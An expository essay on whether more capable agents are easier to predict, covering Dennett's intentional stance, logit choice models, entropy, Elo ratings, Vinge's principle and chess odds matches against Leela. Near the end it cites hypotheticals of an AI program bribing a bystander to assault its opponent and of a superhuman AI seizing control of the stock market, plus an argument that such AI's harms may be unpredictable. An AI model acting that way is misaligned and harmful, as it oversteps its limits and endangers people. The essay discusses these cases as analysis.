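# Whether Rationality Makes Capable Agents Easier to Predict

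## What is predicted when an agent is predicted

Predicting an agent means saying in advance what it will do or what will result from its actions. In economics and game theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. People often predict one another by assuming good sense. For example, a driver expects oncoming cars to stay in their lane because the people in them want to live. Economists have turned this habit into a method: they assume that an agent is rational, work out which action best serves its goal, and predict that action.

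If the method is sound, more capable agents ought to be easier to predict. They come closer to the best action, so anyone who can work out that action can predict them. Capability here means how reliably an agent finds actions that serve its goal in a given domain, such as chess or parcel delivery.

A very good player seems easy to predict in some board games and hard to predict in others. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, and a short list of rules is enough to play perfectly. If the first player opens in a corner, the second must reply in the centre to avoid a forced loss, so anyone who knows this can predict a perfect player's reply. In harder games, strong programs win with moves that experts did not expect. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a chess position in which most players would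 capture with the rook and press on with their attack. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, instead moves its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The paper also cites the 37th move of a game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

### Moves, probabilities and outcomes

The word "predict" covers several tasks. Move prediction means naming the particular action an agent will take. Distribution prediction means giving the correct probability of each action, without knowing which one the agent will take. The statistical model of chess players in *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) is meant to do this by assigning a probability to every possible move. Outcome prediction means forecasting the result, such as a won game, without forecasting the actions that lead to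 it.

A forecaster can predict the distribution of an agent's choices and their outcomes well, but predict individual choices badly. Suppose an experienced courier has to get a parcel across a river before nine each morning, and checks the traffic before choosing a bridge or a tunnel. Over 100 mornings she takes each route 50 times, in no obvious order, and arrives in time on 90 of them. A forecaster who has this record but no traffic news can put 50% on each route. That forecast gets the distribution exactly right, but it is no better than a coin toss at predicting which route she will take tomorrow. The same forecaster can predict every morning that she will arrive in time, and be right nine times out of ten.

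A novice given the same job always takes the bridge, even when it is jammed, and arrives in time on 50 mornings out of 100. The forecaster predicts the novice's route correctly every day but cannot predict when the parcel will arrive.

What a forecaster needs to predict depends on what the forecast is for. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, concentrates on outcomes. Passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether they will arrive safely, but they don't need to know every turn. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may want wording it could not have foreseen, as long as the speech offends nobody and sells the product. The paper also points out that a predictable outcome need not be good. A system that always gets the worst possible result is as predictable as one that always gets the best.

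### Accuracy, calibration and entropy

The simplest measure of a forecast is top-choice accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecaster's first-ranked option occurs. It is easy to understand, but it ignores what the forecaster thought about the other options.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. A forecaster can achieve this without knowing much about the subject. *Vingean uncertainty*, an Arbital encyclopedia article about predicting agents smarter than oneself, gives the example of a chess program with 20 legal moves and a forecaster who gives each move a 5% chance. The program will play exactly one of the 20, so one in 20 of the forecaster's 5% predictions comes true, and the forecaster is sure to be well calibrated while knowing nothing about chess except the rules.

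Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward both calibration and informativeness. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the experienced courier's route, a forecaster who says "bridge, 50%" scores 0.25 every morning. One who says "bridge, 90%" scores 0.01 on bridge mornings and 0.81 on tunnel mornings, an average of 0.41. Both would name the right route half the time, so top-choice accuracy does not distinguish the overconfident forecaster from the careful one.

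A forecaster can predict a distribution perfectly and still score poorly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows the bias exactly still has an average Brier score of 0.21, because knowing the bias does not reveal the next toss. A poor score may therefore come from the forecaster's ignorance or from chance in what is being predicted, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

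Entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities leaves. An option with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise when it occurs, and entropy is the average surprise over all the options:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each side of a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise, so the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In a 90/10 choice, the common option carries about 0.15 bits and the rare one about 3.32. The rare one turns up only one time in ten, and the average comes to about 0.47 bits. A choice with only one possible result has an entropy of zero. For the two couriers, seen by a forecaster who has only their records:

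| What is forecast | Probabilities | Best top-choice accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced courier's route | 50/50 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Experienced courier's arrival | 90/10 | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Novice's route | 100/0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| Novice's arrival | 50/50 | 50% | 1 bit |

With two options, accuracy and entropy provide much the same information about how predictable an agent is. With more options, entropy can vary while accuracy stays the same. If an agent takes its favourite action half the time and the same alternative the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If it spreads the other half evenly over ten alternatives, the best top-choice accuracy is still 50%, but the entropy rises to about 2.66 bits.

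### Goals, games and equilibrium

To predict an agent from its goal, a forecaster needs a way to write the goal down. Economists use utility, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Often only the order of the numbers matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million. The sizes of the numbers matter when the agent has to weigh risks. An action is optimal if no available alternative is better, given the agent's goal and information, and there may be several optimal actions. The encyclopedia describes a rational agent as one that can rank outcomes, can see which actions are likely to lead to which outcomes, and picks the action that leads to the outcome it most prefers, given what others do.

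Many economists, following Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, define utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. The claim that agents maximise their utility is then true by definition, whatever they do, so it can't be used on its own to predict their behaviour. To make a prediction, a forecaster has to specify the agent's goal before the agent acts.

Often the best action depends on what somebody else does. Someone who wants to kick a person down a hill, rather than a rock, has to consider how that person will react. Game theorists call this kind of situation a game, and the agents in it players. The couriers are not in a game, because the traffic does not react to the routes they choose.

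For a small game, take two bakeries in the same street, Ana's and Ben's. Each owner decides the evening before, without telling the other, whether to open at six or at eight. Ana bakes better bread when she has more time. The payoff table shows how many customers each of them gains or loses, with Ana's number first, and each owner's utility is simply that number:

| | Ben opens at six | Ben opens at eight |
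|---|---|---|
| **Ana opens at six** | 10, −10 | 20, −20 |
| **Ana opens at eight** | 0, 0 | 40, −40 |

A strategy is a plan with an instruction for every situation in which the player might have to choose. Ana and Ben each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, so a strategy is just an opening time. If Ben could first read a notice in Ana's window, his strategy would need an instruction for each time she might post. Like noughts and crosses, the game is zero-sum, because whatever one bakery gains the other loses.

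A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Both bakeries opening at six is an equilibrium. If Ana alone switched to eight, her gain would fall from 10 customers to none, and if Ben alone switched, his loss would grow from 10 to 20. In each of the other three cells, at least one of them would do better by switching. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. He added that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same average payoffs. A forecaster who expects the players of such a game to reach an equilibrium can therefore predict the average result without knowing which equilibrium they will reach. In other games, the payoffs may differ between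 equilibria.

The bakery equilibrium lets us predict each owner's move because it specifies one opening time for each of them. Some equilibria let us predict only the probability of each move. In matching pennies, which *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* presents as a simplified rock-paper-scissors, each player in equilibrium chooses between two actions at random with equal probability.

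Ben loses fewer customers by opening at six whatever Ana does, so he doesn't need to predict her. Ana does need to predict Ben, because she does better by opening when he does, whether that is six or eight. To reach the equilibrium by reasoning, she has to know Ben's payoffs and that he will act on them. In more complicated games, Ben would also have to know that she knows this, and so on. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

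Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

### What capability might do to predictability

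Capable agents may be easier to predict because they make fewer errors. A weak chess player can go wrong in dozens of ways, and a forecaster has to guess which. A stronger player makes fewer mistakes, and when there is only one best move, a perfect player is certain to play it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about machines far more intelligent than people. If several such machines competed, he wrote, some aspects of their behaviour should be "predictable from considerations of economic rationality" (quoted in Yampolskiy, *Unpredictability of AI*, 2019).

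The rival expectation is that a more capable agent will choose actions the forecaster cannot work out. Arbital makes the case with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a person who plays worse cannot predict them all. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction and concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. He accepts that statistical forecasts may still beat chance, and Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where the forecaster may already know the best play.

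The first expectation assumes a forecaster who can find the best action, and the second assumes one who cannot. The answer may therefore depend on who predicts and with what resources. A colleague with the morning's traffic news could name the experienced courier's route on most days, although the courier's record alone would not help a forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accounts for this by defining unpredictability as the lowest average error that any forecasting method can reach within given limits on data and computing. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. For two of them, a simple formula forecasts the results well from one input, either how winding the road is or how foggy the weather is. Two more need both inputs, and for the last two no simple formula works even with both.

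Entropy can also be defined to account for an observer's computational limits. Ordinary entropy does not depend on how hard the probabilities are to compute. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, that move has zero entropy for an observer with a copy of the program and time to run it, but this is little help to the program's opponent. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines entropy relative to a set of permitted models, as the smallest average surprise that any of them can achieve. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) limits running time instead, and changing that limit changes what looks structured and what looks random.

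A forecaster's resources also include what the forecaster has learned. Schut and colleagues had four top grandmasters study chess positions and the moves AlphaZero chose in them. Afterwards the grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's moves, though the program had not changed.

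## Predicting behaviour by assuming rationality

A forecaster who has never seen an agent act can sometimes predict its behaviour from what it wants and knows. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) gave the example of a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. In principle, the player could trace the electric currents through the machine. Dennett called this the physical stance and thought it hopelessly laborious for a computer. A player who had the program could instead follow its instructions to find the move it was designed to make. Dennett called this the design stance, but he thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player could still assume that the computer was rational, work out the best move given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the position on the board,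 and predict that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

The same method works outside chess. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, even if we have never studied mice in mazes. Dennett also predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than 900 would say 35. He needed no theory of how mathematicians think, only the assumption that they could get the answer right and wanted to. Whether a chess computer really has beliefs and desires doesn't affect the forecast either, because its opponent would do the same calculation in both cases.

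Often the method only shortens the list of likely actions. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have anything to be said for them. If a forecaster treats all the remaining moves as equally likely, cutting 20 moves to six reduces the entropy from 4.32 bits to 2.58. Dennett admitted that the method cannot predict exactly when a stock trader will buy or sell, but thought it could support a confident forecast that a particular trader will not buy utilities today.

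A less detailed forecast can also be very robust. In another of Dennett's examples, a woman takes a phone call and learns that her husband will be home within the hour, bringing his boss and a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics would have to calculate every turn and touch of the brakes to make the same forecast.

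### Why inner workings may not matter

Herbert Simon (1996) argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that a forecaster can often ignore what goes on inside an agent when design or evolution has adapted it to a purpose. Someone who looks at an Arctic landscape can predict that most of the animals there will be white, knowing little about them except that they hunt or hide by sight and have adapted to the place. In the same way, economists predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales tax without knowing how its managers make decisions.

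A system's inner workings become visible when its task is too hard for it. A bridge behaves like any other level surface until somebody overloads it, and we learn about the strength of its materials only then. Similarly, we learn only what an electric motor's job requires from watching it, unless the job calls for a faster reversal than the motor can manage. Its behaviour then also depends on its physical limits. A more capable agent reaches its limits less often, so a forecaster can more often predict its behaviour without knowing what they are.

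But then the forecaster has to know the agent's surroundings. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of the same book, Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. Its path twists because the beach is uneven, and the ant itself may be simple. Simon suggested that the same is true of human thinking, provided we count what people remember as part of their surroundings. Without a map of the beach, a forecaster who knows where the ant lives can predict where it will end up, but not which way it will turn. The experienced courier's route depends on the traffic in the same way.

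The economist Milton Friedman argued that rational agents need not do the calculations that a forecaster uses to predict them. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, he considered an expert billiard player. He thought we could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player measured every angle by eye and solved the equations for the best path of the balls. Real players do not do this, but a player who could not get much the same results in some other way would not be an expert. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and maximised their expected profits.

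Friedman reported no measurements of billiard shots. His example is easiest to accept when there is one obvious ball to aim for. The equations show how to pot a given ball, but to predict which ball the player will choose, the forecaster also has to compare the positions each shot would leave.

Friedman accepted that a theory of this kind works only in some circumstances. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof but useless for a feather. He considered it part of the theory to state where the formula works.

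### The argument in five premises

For predictions from rationality, the circumstances can be written as five premises:

1. The forecaster knows the agent's goal.
2. The forecaster knows which options the agent has and what information it has about them.
3. The agent finds the best action and takes it.
4. The forecaster can find the best action too.
5. There is only one best action.

If all five are true, the forecaster can name the agent's action in advance. They are very nearly true of the mathematicians and seven times five. (Dennett allowed for a few who would mishear the question or refuse to cooperate.)

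A forecaster who assumes that an agent is rational can still predict its behaviour wrongly if they don't know its goal. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), a paper from the early 1980s, describes a man called Brown who dislikes hot weather but holidays in the Nevada desert because he collects spiders and wants one that lives only there. A forecaster who knows about his dislike of heat but not about the spiders will expect him to go somewhere cooler. If Brown were better at planning, he might find his spider sooner, but that would not help the forecaster guess where he was going.

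A forecaster who knows an agent's goal may still be wrong about its information. In chess, the best move can depend on what a player knows about the opponent. Dennett gave the example of a computer that might have the information that he could not see four moves ahead. A trap that takes four moves to spring may be the computer's best choice if it has this information, but otherwise it may have no reason to prefer the trap to a sounder move.

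An agent that makes mistakes may not take the best action, even when the forecaster has correctly identified it. If the forecaster is the weaker player, the agent may take a best action that the forecaster can't find. This was less of a problem in 1971, because strong human players could still beat the best chess programs. When several actions are equally good, even a perfect forecaster can only list them.

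Greater capability makes it more likely that the agent finds the best action, but it does not make the other premises more likely to be true. The forecaster still has to work out what the agent wants and knows, and how it chooses between equally good actions. Greater capability can also make prediction harder if the agent finds good actions that the forecaster would have missed.

### Agents that usually choose well

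No real agent always finds the best action. A common way to allow for this is the quantal response model, also called the logit model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b))

Here u(a) is the utility of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly the agent's choices respond to differences in utility. At λ = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows it chooses actions with less than the highest utility less often. The size of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities, since multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

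Take three actions with utilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0:

| λ | Best action (1.0) | Second best (0.9) | Worst (0) | Entropy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.48 bits | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.84 bits | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 bits | 1.00 |

A forecaster who knows the utilities and λ can predict a more capable agent more easily, whatever the utilities are, unless all the actions are equally good.

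Performance improves sooner than predictability, though. At λ = 10 the agent almost never takes the worst action, and it gets 97% of the utility a perfect agent would get. But a forecaster who always predicts the best action is still wrong 27% of the time, because the agent continues to make mistakes that lose little utility.

The less utility a mistake loses, the higher λ must be before the mistake becomes rare. In the model, the best action is exp(λd) times as likely as the second best, where d is the difference in their utilities. If the difference is 0.1, the agent takes the best action 99% of the time once λ reaches about 46. If the difference is 0.01, λ has to reach about 460.

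If the two best options have equal utility, no value of λ is enough to predict which one the agent will choose. With utilities of 1.0, 1.0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 at λ = 1, and about 0.50, 0.50 and almost 0 at λ = 10. The forecaster is then left with one bit of uncertainty, however capable the agent becomes.

### Predictable mistakes

In the logit model, mistakes are random, and those that lose more value are less likely. But many real mistakes follow a rule. An agent that always took the action worth 0.9 would be perfectly predictable to anyone who had watched it for a while, yet no value of λ gives that action a probability above about 42%.

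The intentional stance can predict some mistakes, because the agent is acting sensibly on false information. Suppose we train a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, and then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Dennett predicts that he will press the button under the line that looks longer.

Stich objected that we also predict and explain people's behaviour by their bad reasoning. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat him. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person did not know or did not want, and question their rationality only later. Stich thought this was wrong for ordinary mistakes. *Could Man Be an Irrational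 Animal?* (Stich, 1985) later discussed experiments in which people seemed to depart systematically from the rules of good reasoning.

Dennett accepted that we can foresee lapses. His example, in a note that Stich quotes, is predicting that a chess player will forget about the opponent's knight once the opponent has moved the queen. But he regarded such predictions as rough generalisations from experience, and thought that supporting them rigorously would turn them into predictions from the design stance or the physical stance.

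Dennett also argued that we have to assume some rationality to predict anything. Unless we suppose that people draw at least the obvious conclusions from what they believe, we can't rule out any action, however stupid. This seems right even for the lemonade stand. Someone who expects the boy to get the change wrong still assumes that he wants to sell lemonade and knows that customers expect change. But the argument doesn't require the boy to be perfectly rational. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that an agent can have beliefs and desires even if its powers of deduction are far from perfect, and Dennett himself recommended starting from perfect rationality and revising downward.

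Stich thought we understand others by comparing them with ourselves instead of assuming they are rational. On his account, we easily understand mistakes we also make, but we can't understand someone who reasons in a way we can't imagine reasoning. If he is right, an agent that reasons much better than the forecaster could be as hard to understand in this way as one that reasons much worse.

They also disagreed about how rational we should expect people to be. Dennett thought evolution had designed people to believe and want mostly what they ought to. Stich replied that evolution can favour false beliefs. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid every similar food, although most are harmless. A forecaster who assumes that the animal's beliefs are true will wrongly expect it to eat the harmless ones, while one who knows it is overcautious will correctly predict that it won't.

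Whether greater capability helps a forecaster therefore depends partly on which mistakes it removes and whether the forecaster already knew about them. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger will work out 52 − 38 as 26. A teacher who has spotted this rule can predict that answer exactly, while a stranger who expects the correct answer, 14, will be wrong. Once the pupil learns to subtract properly, the stranger's forecasts improve, but the teacher's were already perfect. If the pupil's mistakes had been random, removing them would have improved the teacher's forecasts too.

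## Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves

A forecaster who cannot find the best action may still be able to predict what a capable agent will achieve. The idea goes back to a problem in writing fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" that would be about the first human with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, but he once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In an account quoted by Arbital, Vinge concludes that extrapolation breaks down when we try to imagine intelligences greater than our own. But an author can still write that a plan worked, even if he isn't clever enough to think of the plan himself.

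The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a great chess player if we can't predict his moves. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player trying to predict either player's move can only look for the best one, and so makes the same forecast for both in any position. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change these forecasts, but it does lead the weak player to give a higher probability to a win for Kasparov.

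Yudkowsky's everyday example is a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. At each junction the passenger doesn't know which way the friend will go, but is confident that they will reach the airport. With most predictions, we can work out the steps as well as the outcome. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by calculating their movements step by step. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, we can work out which side will be up after 100 minutes without going through the steps, but the same rule would also give us any of the steps. The passenger can predict only the destination, and to do so needs to know that the friend wants to get there in time, plans competently and knows the city, but not where the journey starts.

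One reader of the post replied that there was nothing strange about this, because a thermostat does the same. If we set one to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are there. The comparison seems right. The temperature stays the same because the thermostat adjusts the heating as circumstances change. An agent's results can therefore be easier to predict than its actions even if it is no cleverer than the forecaster, as long as it responds to something the forecaster can't see.

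### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises Campbell's objection to domains too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. For example, anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it does.

The argument rules out only perfect prediction. In a game of 40 moves, a forecaster who correctly predicts 95% of Deep Blue's moves is wrong twice on average. If she played her own predictions, one of those errors could lose her the game. A much weaker player might therefore be able to predict most of a stronger player's moves.

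How long the prediction takes also matters. A reader of the Arbital page pointed out that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper and get its exact move. Dennett called this approach the design stance. It would work, but it would take far too long to be useful in a game, and the principle is about what people can predict without a machine's help.

A forecaster may also predict a better strategy without adopting it. In an online discussion, *more on predicting agents*, one participant imagines that Alice favours teamwork, Bob favours independence, and both know this. Each can predict what the other will do but thinks their own way is better. Whoever is wrong does worse despite having predicted the better strategy. This is less likely in chess, where anyone can look up Deep Blue's results and see that its moves are worth copying.

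An agent can be unpredictable without being capable. Another participant in the same discussion noted that nothing is harder to predict than a true random number generator, which isn't intelligent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a less extreme case, a program that searches among options people find hard to think of. The program's strategies may surprise us even if it is less competent than we are overall.

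In theory, perfect play in chess is as predictable as in noughts and crosses. Plus Magazine's *Practice makes perfect* explains that two perfect players would know 100 moves in advance how the game would end. But nobody can do the calculation, so this doesn't help a human forecaster. Even noughts and crosses is predictable only as long as the agent is limited to moves on the board. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

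### RandomBlue

Another reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, the hole at the bottom of the machine. A third replied that if we knew the chances of the ball bouncing left or right at each point, we could work out that it would reach the bottom, but a weak player who knew the chances of each of Kasparov's moves still could not work out who would win.

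Arbital illustrates the same point with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. A forecaster playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its legal moves on every turn, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. In any position, the forecaster makes the same prediction for RandomBlue's move as for Deep Blue's, with the same entropy, but expects to do much better against RandomBlue. *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) has an earlier version of the example, in which a computer picks moves at random from Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov's moves.

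Such a player could make dreadful moves, because a forecaster who is weak at chess can't recognise every bad move. If the forecaster's probabilities leave a 3% chance of a serious blunder on each turn, the chance of at least one in 40 moves is about 70%. One reader doubted that the computer would play so badly, because Yudkowsky would give zero probability to any move he was sure Kasparov would never make, but this excludes only the bad moves that Yudkowsky recognises.

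A single move is enough to show how the two programs differ. Suppose Deep Blue can either give up a piece to attack the king or make a quiet move. The forecaster can't calculate whether the sacrifice works, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it wins by force and a 90% chance that it loses. The quiet move gives a 60% chance of winning either way. Deep Blue can do the calculation, and will sacrifice the piece only if this wins. The forecaster therefore gives the sacrifice a probability of 10%, and RandomBlue plays it 10% of the time, whether or not it works. To keep the comparison to one move, suppose that Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in both cases. The forecaster's probabilities are then:

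| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| It sacrifices the piece | 10% | 10% |
| It wins, as judged before the move | 64% | 55% |
| It wins, as judged after a sacrifice | 100% | 10% |
| It wins, as judged after a quiet move | 60% | 60% |

The sacrifice is equally surprising from both programs, but it is bad news for the opponent only if Deep Blue plays it. Deep Blue has compared the moves, so the forecaster can infer from its choice that the sacrifice works. The forecaster learns nothing about the position from RandomBlue's choice and still thinks the sacrifice will probably lose. The same reasoning applies when the forecaster is less sure of Deep Blue's calculations. If Deep Blue chooses a move that looked poor, either that move is better than it looked or the alternatives are worse.

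The difference exists only because the forecaster can't calculate far enough. Whether the sacrifice works follows from the rules of chess, so a forecaster with enough computing power would know the answer and give the sacrifice a probability of either 0% or 100%. RandomBlue would then make the same choice as Deep Blue. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested letting Kasparov supply the probabilities for his own moves, which should produce a very strong random player. If the person supplying them could solve chess completely, the random player would play perfectly.

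An observer who lacks information can find an agent's moves hard to predict, just as one who lacks computing power can. An observer who has only the record of routes would find the experienced courier as hard to predict as a courier who tossed a coin to choose between the bridge and the tunnel. But if each route is clear on half the mornings, the coin-tosser would arrive on time only half the time. The experienced courier arrives on time 90% of the time because she has seen the traffic news.

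The forecaster needs to know what kind of agent is making the surprising moves. Another reader observed that we can also be confident of the result when an opponent moves completely at random. We can't predict the moves, but we expect to win, and a surprisingly stupid move makes us more confident.

### How confident to be in the result

Chess players can estimate the result of a game without looking at the board. The Elo system rates players by their past results. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

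E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating difference | Expected score | Entropy of the result, if there are no draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The formula doesn't separate wins from draws, so a score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and nine losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

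The prediction depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. If both players improve by 500 points, the result is as hard to predict as before. In a contest, greater capability therefore makes the outcome more predictable only if it widens the gap between the two sides. This happens when the favourite improves, whereas an underdog who improves makes the result less certain until the two are level.

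### Actions the forecaster cannot improve on

An agent may be so capable that a forecaster can't improve on any of its choices. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to a particular person and in a particular domain, if its strategy always satisfies its own preferences at least as well, in expectation, as the best strategy that person can think of. A related property, epistemic efficiency, means that the person can't predict which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. Arbital illustrates it with prices in busy stock markets.

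This allows a limited kind of move prediction. Suppose someone claims an efficient agent will do X, but the forecaster can think of an available action Y that seems better for the agent's goal. The forecaster should expect the agent not to do X. It may not do Y either, because it may have found something better still. If it does X, the forecaster should conclude that X was better than it looked or that Y had a hidden flaw.

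As an agent becomes efficient, it also loses habits that a forecaster could have used. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a chess engine of 1985 with one of 2015. Someone watching the older engine might notice it moving its queen more often than it needed to. An ordinary player can see no such habit in the newer one, and can explain its moves only by saying that they were likely to win. Similarly, the teacher in the subtraction example could no longer use the pupil's faulty rule once the pupil had learned to subtract.

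Efficiency is relative to the person judging. According to Arbital, an ordinary player should treat a modern chess engine as efficient, but a grandmaster with hours to think might sometimes find a better move. Arbital also describes companies as inefficient, even by ordinary human standards. A company's share price often rises when it corrects a mistake that investors had known about for years. A forecaster who assumed the company would never make an obvious mistake would have been wrong all that time.

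### Chess with a missing piece

To predict an outcome from an agent's skill, a forecaster has to know the agent's goal, or at least some of its subgoals, and the agent has to be able to bring the outcome about. Even Kasparov can't force a win at noughts and crosses against someone who knows the game. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes another kind of problem, in which the best solution is like a peak hidden on a flat plain, with nothing nearby to show where it is. Guessing the code of a combination lock is one example, and a cleverer guesser may do no better at it than anyone else.

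Odds games, in which a top chess engine starts without one of its pieces, show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. In an ordinary game, a forecaster can be almost certain that the engine will beat any human. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025) reported three matches between Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, and versions of the engine Leela adapted for odds play. Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight. He expected to do much better when it started without a rook, but lost 9.5–4.5. He drew the third match, in which Leela started without its queen and the games were even faster. By the Elo formula, Leela played about 340 points better than Nakamura when it was missing a knight and about 130 points better when it was missing a rook, though these figures come from only 16 and 14 games.

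*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a public challenge in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Kaufman, who ran the challenge, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Each side had three minutes for the whole game, and Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at this speed, but only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, winning 20–14 after a losing first day. The next best result was a 25–32 loss.

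A forecaster who knew only that Leela was far better than any human at ordinary chess would have been right about most of these matches, but wrong about Xiong's. Leela performed more than 100 Elo points better in games without the extra second, though practice may explain part of the gap, because most of the slower games came after players had gained experience at the faster speed. Kaufman was sure that Leela's results would get worse with each added minute. The players' goal also mattered, because draws were fairly easy to get but players couldn't win the prize with draws alone. Leela would usually repeat moves if it was still far behind, which made draws easier.

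These games depend on more than skill at ordinary chess. Kaufman said that the adapted versions were far better at odds play than any normal engine, at least against programs trained on human games. They avoid equal trades, since it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. One forum member thought this was a trick that worked only on people, but Kaufman said it was the best strategy against engines too.

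Arbital suggests that a superhuman AI might overcome much greater disadvantages outside games, for example by turning $1,000 into control of the stock market within a month. The chess results support the idea that skill can make up for a large handicap. But Nakamura misjudged the effect of a missing rook in a game he had played all his life, and forecasters know much less about how large a handicap skill can overcome in markets or wars.

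### Whether smarter systems are predictable at all

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it may be impossible to predict the behaviour of AI systems more intelligent than us. They agree that safety doesn't require us to predict every action, only whether the results will be acceptable, for example whether humanity will survive. But they think we may be unable to predict even that.

Their main argument is based on the assumption that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If somebody found a simple procedure for predicting whether a very intelligent system would do harm, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn its own decision without deliberating. This would contradict the assumption, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

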